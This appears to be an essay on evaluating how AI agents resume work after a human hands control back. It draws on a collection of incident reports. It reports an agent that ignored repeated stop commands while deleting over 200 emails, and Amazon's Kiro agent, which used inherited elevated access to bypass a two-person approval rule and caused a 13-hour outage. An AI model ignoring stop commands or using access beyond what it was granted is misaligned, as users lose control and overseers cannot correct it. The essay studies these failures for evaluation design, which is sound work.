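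Incident reports contain failures that experiments miss, but they rarely identify a bad handback. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. It includes 42 cases of "intervention or handoff failure", in which someone tried to stop or override an agent, or to have a human take over, and did not regain control. A handback goes in the opposite direction, returning control to the agent.

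In one case, an agent began deleting emails from a user's inbox and ignored repeated stop commands from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she got to her computer and ended the program. An agent may therefore still be acting while the user believes they have control, so a researcher should check that it stopped before judging how it resumed after the handback.

The 42 cases are 6% of the collection, but public reports don't show how common a failure is. The collection also covers 2016 to 2026 and includes chatbots and driver assistance as well as newer agents.

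Bad handbacks could fall under several other categories. An agent that ignores the user's new limit might count as a "boundary violation" (261 cases), and one that resumes with a mistake nobody notices might count as "failure goes undetected" (152 cases). These totals include many failures that involved no takeover, so they can't be used to estimate the number of bad handbacks.

In another category, with 44 cases, a permission given for one purpose extended to others. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, for example, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours. A user who signs in as an administrator during a manual interval could create the same problem by pressing "resume" before signing out. Ordinary measures of success would miss this, because the agent might finish the task correctly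 and keep every change, yet still have access that the user never meant to give it. An evaluator should therefore compare the agent's permissions before the takeover and after the handback.

The collection also includes a fatal Tesla crash, an extreme case of lapsed supervision. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the driver's hands had been on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite repeated warnings. A study limited to the first minutes after the handback might have found nothing wrong.

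Wang and colleagues point out that the two databases they used do not record how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether anyone could undo the result. Both fields would help identify failed handbacks. If an agent caused harm two actions after a person returned control, investigators would have reason to examine the handback, whereas if the harm came 300 actions later, they would have more reason to ask whether anyone was still supervising.
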